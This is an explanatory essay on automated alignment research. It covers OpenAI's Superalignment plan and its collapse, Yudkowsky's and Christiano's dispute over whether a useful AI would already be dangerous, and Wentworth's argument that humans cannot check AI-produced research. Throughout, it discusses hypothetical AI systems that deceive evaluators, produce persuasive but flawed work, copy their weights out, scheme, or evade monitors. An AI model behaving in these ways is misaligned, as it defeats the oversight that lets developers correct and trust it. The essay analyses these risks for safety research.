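# Can AI systems do alignment research for us? The dispute over automated alignment

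## OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, 2022 to 2024

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to work out how to make other AI systems safe. Several AI companies intend to rely on it because they expect to build systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and the companies hope somewhat weaker AI can do much of the work of finding out. Some critics think an AI good enough to help would already be dangerous. Others doubt that people could tell whether its research was any good. OpenAI set out an early and detailed version of the plan in 2022.

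### Alignment and human feedback

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work. An aligned system can still fail at a task because it lacks the ability, since alignment concerns motives and not knowledge, a distinction made in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

The main method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet. People rank several of its answers to the same request. The developers use these rankings to train a second neural network, the reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a new answer. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers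 update the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

This worked well on the models of the time. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to an untuned model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

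But a reward model learns what raters think is good. If a rater misses the bug in a long program, the buggy program can score as well as a correct one, and a model trained this way may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Leike and his co-authors did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person in all areas, because such a system would do work that people could not evaluate.

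### A minimum viable product

In March 2022 Leike, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed aiming for less than a full solution. He called this goal a "minimum viable product", the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He reasoned that people might never find a permanent solution to alignment by themselves, but they might manage to align an AI just good enough to make faster progress on the problem than they can. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and an AI that could do research would let a company turn money and computer chips into alignment research.

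Leike also saw that automating alignment research could advance AI's capabilities faster than its safety. Much day-to-day alignment work looks like ordinary machine learning research, so a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other. He answered that machine learning research was heading for automation anyway.

The plan that OpenAI published that August had three parts. The first was RLHF. The second was AI systems that help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. This approach is now called scalable oversight, which covers methods, often using AI assistance, that let people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided. For example, OpenAI had trained a model to summarise books, and a rater who had not read a book could check its summary against the model's summaries of its chapters. In another experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own answers, and raters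 who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI's main direction was recursive reward modelling, in which people use an AI assistant to supervise a new system on a harder task, and that system can then help them supervise something harder still.

The last part of the plan was to have AI do alignment research itself. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing the AI's, until AI did almost all of the intellectual labour. OpenAI thought language models suited the job because they know a good deal about human values from their training text, do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box", and can do many research tasks without unrestricted internet access.

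Leike (2022) defended the plan that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, giving five reasons for confidence, including favourable recent evidence about AI and the chance to improve alignment methods by measuring them. Most of the later dispute concerns three claims that he and his colleagues made in these writings and in interviews.

OpenAI claimed that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, especially for evaluators who have AI assistance. Leike never held that evaluation was easy, only that it was easier than generation. He pointed to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, and to peer review, which takes far less effort than the research under review. In the discussion under *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, a forum post linking to his essay, he granted that evaluation is often much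 harder in philosophy and might not always be easier than generation. He wrote that it is easier to imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute than a false technical claim that is just as persuasive and hard to refute. He expected that alignment would urgently need only a few philosophical problems solved. The researcher John Wentworth later focused his criticism on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation.

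**A roughly human-level researcher is enough.** The system needs human-level ability only in the areas that alignment research requires. OpenAI expected such a "narrower" system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one or one much smarter than people. A company could make up for the system's limits by running many copies at high speed.

**Each generation of AI can help align the next**, a process called bootstrapping. The first automated researcher would have to help align only a slightly more capable successor, not a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). That successor would then take on the next step with, in Leike's words, "even more brain power".

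The August plan also listed ways it could fail. AI assistants might amplify their own subtle biases when they help with evaluation, and the hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with training signals. The most serious risk was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". OpenAI acknowledged that its own systems would not be much help in that case.

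### Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI turned the plan into a project with a deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

Leike explained what this meant that month to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Language models already knew far more facts than any person but were worse at arithmetic, so he did not picture an AI matching a person skill for skill. He cared about how a model's research ability compared with its ability to do harm, such as by lying coherently or copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's computers.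 He thought developers could measure both, and that the order in which these abilities appear was an empirical question.

He divided the work into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, which he expected the AI industry to automate without his help. The second was everything particular to alignment, from choosing a research direction to deciding which experiment would improve scalable oversight, and his team's job was to automate it. He expected AI to take over one type of task at a time rather than replace whole employees. The first tasks would be small and well defined. A model might read a finished paper and suggest follow-up experiments, or write the code for an experiment.

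Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the part left to people limits the whole: if people still do one task in a hundred, their output can rise at most about a hundredfold. Filan raised the concern that a system doing 99.9% of alignment research would presumably have to decide what the field needs, which is a long-range judgement and a large share of the difficulty. Leike replied that developers could put the wider goals into the model's instructions and have people rate each suggestion as it came, so that training never rewarded the model for outcomes years away. They could then chain the small tasks together. He accepted that this might produce a weaker researcher than training on final results would, but an internal researcher only has to be useful and trustworthy, and doesn't have to compete in a market as a chatbot does.

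The reply lowers the risk that training produces an AI with long-term goals of its own. It also depends more on the claim about evaluation, because people must judge whether a research direction is promising before anyone has seen where it leads.

#### Training, validation and stress tests

The design had three steps. The first was a training signal that would still work on tasks people find hard to evaluate. Scalable oversight would supply much of it, and Leike described a way to measure whether a given form of oversight works:

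1. Take an answer, and have a person or a model plant a subtle flaw in a copy of it.
2. Show an evaluator one of the two versions at random, with or without AI assistance, and count how often the evaluator catches the flaw.
3. Train the model to tell flawed versions from sound ones, and record its accuracy.
4. Ask the model to write critiques, and count how often they mention the flaw.

Leike called the difference between the last two numbers the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap means the model can detect problems it leaves out of its critiques. The method does not need experts to supply correct answers, which is useful in a field where experts disagree about what good work looks like.

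Filan worried that the process could settle on the wrong standard. The first assistant might learn to write critiques that merely sound right. People who rely on it would then get better at spotting what sounds wrong, and they would train the next assistant to the same standard. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and one of the main things to test by experiment. The gap is also more informative about flaws that a person or model already knew how to plant than about a mistaken research idea whose error nobody has recognised.

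People cannot look at everything a model does, so the team also studied generalisation, meaning how training on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they cannot. Its researchers split existing datasets into hard problems and easy ones that a small model gets right, and looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set.

The next step was validation, for which the team wanted evidence it had not used in training, because a model that sincerely tries to help and one that only pretends to may produce the same research. It planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal workings. The second search is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike said that most of the explanations were poor, but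 that the process could run across an entire model. He regarded interpretability as valuable but neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment.

In the final step, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. Leike wanted to know how hard it is to make a model that lies consistently enough to pass every check. The models would pursue stand-in goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, so that a model that succeeded would do no damage.

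#### The deadline and the pledge

OpenAI gave the team four years, until mid-2027, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". A solution had to include evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety communities. To meet that deadline, Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which alignment techniques to use and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. A play-money prediction market that Filan mentioned gave 15%, but that was for success within the four years, which is harder.

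The company also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. Leike said this included chips on order as well as those already in use, and that it was probably the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment. The strategy depended on this computing power because the automated researcher was meant to convert it into alignment research.

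### The end of the team

The team lasted ten months. Leike posted "I resigned" on May 15, 2024, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. Two days later he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into other research.

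Sutskever had by then been absent for months. He had voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing sources, that his absence left the team with no one who had enough standing to win arguments over computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after November, while another said it had existed from the start. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

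Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Their account agrees with what Leike said publicly, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The pledge covered four years, so providing little in the first year did not strictly break it. But refusing the team's routine requests and then closing it is strong evidence that OpenAI's commitment was much weaker than its announcement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn read as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman and Wu had also left by late August, so all three people who wrote the 2022 plan were gone. Collin Burns, who had led the work on generalisation, had left too.

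The closure is weak evidence about whether the idea can work, since the team never built an automated researcher. In December 2023 it published experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model's judgements train a stronger one. This was a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Leike had told Filan that his team tried GPT-4 on alignment research tasks and found it "just not very useful" because the model was not smart enough.

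## Yudkowsky's objection that a capable enough AI is already dangerous, and Christiano's reply

Before OpenAI published its plan, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued that a model strong enough to help with alignment would be too dangerous to use. He thinks a weak AI cannot solve alignment, and an AI that can solve it has the planning ability and knowledge of human minds that make it a threat. OpenAI listed this possibility as a risk to its plan, while Yudkowsky expects it to happen.

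### The dilemma

Yudkowsky set out much of the argument in a written debate that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in September 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more optimistic because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work at some point. Yudkowsky asked readers not to single out any of his points as the main one, because people get stuck in different places and what he says changes a great deal with the person he is talking to. Put in order, his points make this argument:

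1. Once developers can scale AGI to dangerous levels, the few who have it will get between three months and two years, at best, before too many others have it too. Someone must use that time to stop the others from destroying the world. Yudkowsky calls such a step a "pivotal act".
2. People cannot do this unaided, or they could do it today. The AI must therefore do something beyond human ability, which rules out an AI that is safe only because it is weak.
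3. Solving alignment takes especially dangerous abilities. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Yudkowsky thought that even engineering self-replicating nanomachines would be less dangerous.
4. These abilities come together with the ability to take over. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not its developers wanted that. In the same way, a system that solves hard problems has learned to search for actions that bring about a result, and the search works just as well for results nobody wanted.
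5. An AI that can solve alignment can therefore do catastrophic harm, so its developers need to have aligned it before they ask for its help.

This argument is about what the AI could do. A catastrophe also requires an AI that wants the wrong things, and Yudkowsky argues separately that training will produce one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and that developers cannot control what it wants.

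The book also rejects the plan to have AI do the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to find the solution by itself "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They accept that AI could help with interpretability, but answer that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They set the bar so high because, according to their online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, proposals for solving alignment directly tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence, and scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years.

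Soares applies the objection to science more generally. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, summarised Soares's view that there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that really advances a field would be dangerous. On this view, the danger starts in training, before anyone has asked the AI about alignment.

### Can research ability come without the danger?

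Ngo objected most strongly to the claim that an AI would gain these abilities together. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Evolution had shaped human brains to seek power and hardly at all to do science, so he thought it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's scientific ability than one equally good at taking over the world. He imagined an AI that developers train on experiments lasting hours or days. It might be excellent at extracting patterns from data but still lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training had not rewarded a long memory.

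Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without learning to plan in general. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would make that the top research priority. But he thought science was more dangerous than mathematics because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and designing experiments, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data people had collected would fall somewhere in between, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis.

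He was also wary of relying on a short memory. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and then handled about 4,000.

After these concessions, the dispute is about what alignment research involves. Some interpretability work on a finished model resembles analyzing existing data. Choosing research directions, which Leike also wanted to automate, looks much more like the active science that worried Yudkowsky. By 2026 AI systems had proved long-open theorems without causing a catastrophe, which is consistent with both men's positions.

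Neither could settle the matter by argument. Yudkowsky said he had never managed to explain the pattern he believed these abilities share, and that people might need exercises to see it. He argued that anyone who doesn't know the pattern will overestimate how separable the abilities are. Ngo replied that people who don't know the mechanisms behind abilities can also make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears might assume that any mind that sees must also hear. His claim that the abilities are hard to separate remains plausible, but this exchange gives little reason to be very confident in it.

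### Christiano on which abilities arrive first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied in June 2022 to a long list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky had just published. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed with much of the list. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and he did not expect any strong technical barrier to keep it near human level. But he thought Yudkowsky had probably underestimated how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous.

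Christiano reasoned that research help comes in degrees. An AI can help a little with generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes long before it can double the pace of AI research. He expected that by the time AI doubled that pace, it would also greatly speed up alignment research. To Christiano, Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI that improves itself extremely fast before it makes superhuman contributions to anything else. Christiano instead pictured self-improvement as ordinary research and development, at which AI systems would gradually get better.

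Christiano did not expect AI systems to hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to strike, because developers constantly train their models to do impressive things, and this training selects against a model that holds back. He expected that before any AI could develop nanotechnology, people would have seen other AI systems do work only slightly less impressive.

Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will be very good at manipulation by the time it could perform a pivotal act. He argued that an AI with a human-like mix of talents would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. Developers can make it more likely that research comes first by training AI mainly for research, giving it research tools and having many AIs collaborate. He added, very tentatively, that AI's natural advantage probably lies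 in research, because research is so unlike anything people evolved to do.

Christiano also rejected the claim that a pivotal act is necessary. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. If many modest contributions are enough, no single system has to be powerful enough to save the world.

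Christiano said he was mostly stating these disagreements, not arguing for them, and he has been less sure of the outcome than his list might suggest. Commenting on Leike's 2022 proposal, he said a significant part of his optimism came from weak AI systems helping with alignment. He thought that making sure people get good alignment research out of early AI was about as important as having people do the research themselves. In the same discussion, he gave roughly even odds that AI would become better than people at advancing AI before it had produced that progress on alignment.

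### Useful before dangerous

The disagreement comes down to an inequality. Let U be the capability an AI needs to do useful alignment research, and D the capability at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's plan needs

U < D.

If U is at least as high as D, developers need to have already aligned any AI that could help them. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, since an AI may be very good at mathematics and poor at persuasion, but it shows where the two men differ.

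U depends on what counts as useful. Debugging an experiment takes far less ability than finding a method that will align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about the capability needed to solve the whole problem, and Christiano's is about the capability needed to help with parts of it. Both could be right:

U for parts of the problem < D < U for the whole problem.

In that case no AI can safely provide a complete solution, so the plan depends on bootstrapping. AI systems below D would have to give people enough help to align the first system above D.

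According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that developers can test without risking everyone's lives is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. In their view, trusting methods that worked on the weaker AI is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. If AI improves without a sudden jump, methods that worked on one system have a fair chance of working on the next. Christiano likewise expects developers to keep training models as their intelligence gradually rises.

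Gradual progress makes each system a smaller step up from the last, but one system will still be the first that could defeat humans if it tried. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work the first time it really matters. He disagrees only in thinking that people can learn something useful from earlier failures.

D also depends on the world around the AI. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make a takeover harder, and that cheap, fast models could monitor a more capable one for signs of malice. These defences raise D, which leaves more room for useful AI below it.

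### Whether a human-level researcher is enough

Leike claimed that an AI roughly as capable as a human researcher would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would be too weak. Human researchers have not solved the problem, and they predict in their book that an honest human-level AI would tell its makers it could not solve it either. In their view, the makers would need an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and they could not trust it.

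Leike's answer was to run many copies at high speed. Christiano similarly expected AI's speed and low cost to transform the world well before AI needed superhuman understanding of most of it. Many copies of a good researcher could solve alignment if it takes only a large number of competent experiments, but if it takes an idea that nobody at human level is likely to have, most of the extra copies will repeat the same failed approaches.

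"Human-level" also covers a wide range. Yudkowsky usually regards the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as narrow, but he told Ngo that it mattered here. He thought an AI at the bottom of that range, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and he was more worried about one at the top. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the bar for Leike's "minimum viable product" at the top of the range, with research at or above the level of the best human experts.

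Running more copies of an AI increases the danger as well as the output. One human-level AI may be unable to defeat a company's security staff, but ten thousand fast copies working together might succeed. A fair comparison of U with D therefore has to count all the copies for both.

### The race with capabilities research

Suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers then have a period in which they can use it for that research, but the same AI can also speed up capabilities research and so shorten the period. Christiano expects AI to accelerate both kinds of research, and he grants that this doesn't make the problem go away.

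Bootstrapping would require developers to slow down at the right moment. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* considers this an important difficulty, because it is hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. Rob Bensinger reported in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish a plan but disagreed with its content. One reader replied that using each model to align the next makes sense only if the company can hold back the next model until the alignment work is finished, or if the current model will do no lethal harm in the meantime. The reader saw no evidence that OpenAI could hold back.

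A short window could still contain a lot of work. For illustration, if 10,000 AI researchers each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do as much work in a one-year window as 100,000 people.

1 year × 10,000 researchers × 10 = 100,000 researcher-years

A field of 500 people would need 200 years to do as much work. If faster capabilities research cut the window to three months, the total would still be 25,000 researcher-years, or 50 years of work for that field.

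But some research has to be done in order. Suppose the solution takes ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and that a human team would spend two years on each: 18 months thinking and writing code, and six months waiting for training runs. The team would finish in 20 years. AI researchers working ten times as fast would cut the 18 months to 1.8, but the training runs would still take six months, so each step would last 7.8 months and all ten would take six and a half years. In a one-year window they would complete one step. Adding another 10,000 AI researchers wouldn't help, and even if they thought infinitely fast, the training runs would take five years.

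Christiano gave long chains like this as a reason to do alignment research now. If people finished four of the ten steps before the window opened, the AI researchers would need just under four years for the other six. Capabilities researchers also have to wait for training runs, so the outcome depends partly on which field has the longer chain.

### Feedback that is safe to collect

Alignment research may also be harder to automate. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, attributes this to feedback. An AI learns a task most easily when it can try something, see the outcome and adjust. However, the most direct feedback is often the least safe. For example, testing a drug on patients reveals more than testing it in a petri dish, but a failure can kill them.

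Capabilities research provides fairly direct feedback. People may not be able to judge a research idea by looking at it, but they can eventually see whether it raises a model's benchmark scores. Developers can train an AI researcher on those results. Collecting this feedback is fairly safe, even though the resulting AI may be dangerous.

The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it turns on people. Developers cannot run that test and retrain the system if it fails, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker models or the approval of human reviewers, which may not track what they care about. AI companies might therefore automate capabilities research first, and alignment might not be solved in time even if it is solvable in principle. According to the note, much depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with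 reasonably safe and direct feedback.

Christiano is more hopeful about experiments. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, and they can judge progress in interpretability against standards that current methods do not yet meet. But he also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. A bad idea in alignment research may therefore not hurt a company until it is too late, whereas one in capabilities research soon makes its systems perform worse.

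## Wentworth's objection that people could not judge the work, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Wentworth argued that the main obstacle to having AI do alignment research is that people who do not understand a problem usually cannot tell whether someone else has solved it. An AI too weak to threaten anyone could still do harm if people acted on its bad research.

### The client and the expert

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts with a comedy video called *The Expert*, in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. (On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be mutually perpendicular.) The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes, "So in principle, this is possible."

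Wentworth expected people who hand alignment to an AI to be in the client's position. A well-meaning expert might ignore the client's confused request and guess wrong about what the client needs. A less scrupulous one can deliver something that looks right and hide the problems. Proposals to train a language model to write alignment research, or to have copies of it work together, try to improve the expert. Wentworth thought the client's ignorance would limit the results more than the expert's ability would.

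In Wentworth's example, someone asks GPT whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would follow that question on the internet, rather than giving its best guess. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text and is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that the answer must be trustworthy, and nobody notices that it has nothing to do with whether the action is safe. Wentworth thought that at least 30% or so of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, but he expected the real ones to be subtler.

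He considered the video too optimistic, because the client in it has at least hired a real expert. Someone who cannot judge expertise is about as likely to hire a confident fool. The same problem affects RLHF. If raters cannot tell expert writing on alignment from inexpert writing, they will reward whatever they mistake for expertise, and the developers will train the model to produce more of it.

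The client also doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Engineers normally improve a system by finding its faults and fixing them, but a client who is happy with the work sees nothing to fix. Wentworth concluded that trial and error cannot solve the problem.

Better user interfaces might help a little. Wentworth retells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because the gear lever looked like the flap lever beside it. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the gear lever fixed this. But whoever added the wheel knew which mistake to prevent, so the designer of an interface for alignment research would have to be an alignment expert or work closely with one.

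Wentworth advised anyone hoping to outsource alignment to learn more about it themselves. He meant the hard part, aligning systems much smarter than people, not tricks that most people expect to fail on such systems. He admitted that nobody was likely to become a proper expert soon, because there was no such system to test ideas on. Still, he expected a client who understood somewhat more to get somewhat better results.

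In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) summed up the concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributed it to both Yudkowsky and Wentworth. The concern is that if people train an AI to do research they don't know how to do, it will repeat their own bad ideas.

### Outsourcing that works

Readers of Wentworth's post replied that people routinely outsource work they could not do themselves. Tim Cook could not have designed an iPhone, yet Apple sells iPhones that work. Wentworth answered that in such cases, usually either the boss could have done any single piece of the work, or the product is a standard one and other experts notice when someone makes it badly. His own example was his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app for tracking customers, but the app is a mess.

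The uncle did notice that his app was slow and buggy, but he lacked the money to keep hiring developers until he found a good one. Another reader pointed out that non-experts can often judge a finished product without understanding how it works. President Kennedy would not have needed to know rocketry to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV, however, could not have bought a smallpox vaccine that way, because nobody in his time had a standard method for testing whether a medicine worked.

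Outsourcing can work when the buyer can tell whether the final result is good. The buyer can do that for much of an automated researcher's work, such as writing code that runs, but not for aligning a superintelligence, because nobody can safely test the final result.

Readers also objected that human researchers have the same problem without AI, because people who can't recognise a correct solution will have that trouble whether a person or a machine wrote it. A later review of Wentworth's post adds that if ideas were no easier to check than to invent, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince most of the people who matter. Wentworth answered that as people learn more about alignment, they get better at judging solutions, including an AI's.

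Automation could work if people's understanding keeps up with it. That would be difficult under OpenAI's plan, whose main attraction was speed, because thousands of AI researchers could write far more papers than their reviewers could learn from. The review gives outsourcing some chance of working if the developer moves one step at a time and thinks hard about each proposal. The developer would also need strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

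### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike had supported his claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it by pointing to NP, a class of computer science problems. Wentworth objected that NP, by definition, contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the example shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. Most practical problems do not have easily checked solutions. For example, a person shopping for a fridge cannot write down a test for which one best serves their long-term values. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because the buyer could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

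Yudkowsky thinks a persuasive wrong proposal can fool a human judge. An AI that searches for proposals people will approve may find one that exploits the judge's blind spots before it finds one that works. Christiano thinks verification is generally easier than generation and expects careful review to catch most such proposals.

Wentworth gave a counting argument for the pessimistic side. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would convince a human reviewer that they contain a good alignment proposal, but only some of those would actually be good. Because being good is an extra and complicated requirement, he expected the convincing documents to outnumber the good ones exponentially. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to human authors, and would mean that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought this was partly true,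 because fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short. He expected this to reverse quickly as reviews get longer and well-informed critics look for holes.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about which fields alignment resembles. In the discussion of Leike's 2022 proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth claimed that evaluation is no easier than generation where the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises for it. Christiano answered that good work is much easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, physics and computer science, but only slightly easier in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He placed alignment "somewhere in the middle", with large differences between its strands.

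Christiano has also given a reason not to rely too heavily on the record of other sciences. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he notes that researchers often choose problems because they look tractable. People work on alignment because it is important, and nobody has established that it can be solved.

By June 2024 Wentworth thought this one question explained most of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he used the things in his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator, as an example. He believed that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expected AI-produced alignment research to be bad in the same way. He put "approximately-zero probability"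 on Christiano being basically right about verification, but still gave a significant chance that people would successfully outsource most alignment work.

In comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one critic objected that Wentworth had answered the wrong claim. Christiano says that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if checking is hard. By this reasoning, a keyboard's hidden flaws count against his claim only if making a better keyboard from scratch is easier than noticing them. Wentworth replied that people cannot outsource work if their survival depends on even one property of it that they cannot verify.

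I think both are right, and the plan needs more than Christiano's claim.

Suppose AI researchers submit 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers accept all 10 and reject 95% of the unsound ones. Checking is then much easier than producing, but the reviewers still accept about 60 proposals, of which about 50 are unsound. Leike had distinguished the claim that evaluating is easier than generating from the stronger claim that people could avoid ever accepting a bad proposal. He thought the stronger claim unlikely, though he did not rule it out for the first useful systems, and was more optimistic about the weaker one if people had AI assistance. Wrongly rejecting good proposals would matter less, because the AI can write more.

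### Empirical research first

If some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest, developers could automate that part first, as Carlsmith proposed in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025). He separates empirical research, which people can check with experiments, from conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods such as mathematical proof help much. He classifies research by how people can evaluate the result, not by the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because it made predictions that others could test.

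Carlsmith thinks people can judge empirical alignment research about as well as they judge other science. In a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes a "one-two punch" of automating the empirical work first, then using its results to help automate the conceptual work. For example, experiments might show which oversight methods catch errors that researchers have planted, and people could then use those methods on arguments they cannot test.

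He takes some comfort from the fact that other fields have evaluation problems too. These problems also slow down the automation of capabilities research, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But mistakes in other fields may cost less. The solutions could also come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself very quickly and when the risk of scheming is higher. (Scheming means that an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend.)

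Wentworth doubted that empirical feedback would be enough even for ordinary science. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both. He thought one figure rested on a wrong assumption about what the experiment measured, and someone has to suspect that assumption before anyone can test it.

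Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested the explanation, people could probably test it. Wentworth answered that this works only when the AI reports a problem. If he asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key idea, he can usually check any idea it names, but if it says the paper looks good, he can't verify that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, developers will have similar difficulty getting good ideas from AI in capabilities research. This fairly answers the claim that alignment is especially hard to automate, but it doesn't make an AI's review more trustworthy when it finds nothing missing.

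### How the plan could fail without scheming

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop the objection further in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a bootstrapping plan in which each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, and the company deploys the next one if the estimate is low enough.

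Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that honest agents and careful people could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. They set aside two other cases, in which a scheming agent sabotages this process or the researchers fail to find a solution and know that they have failed.

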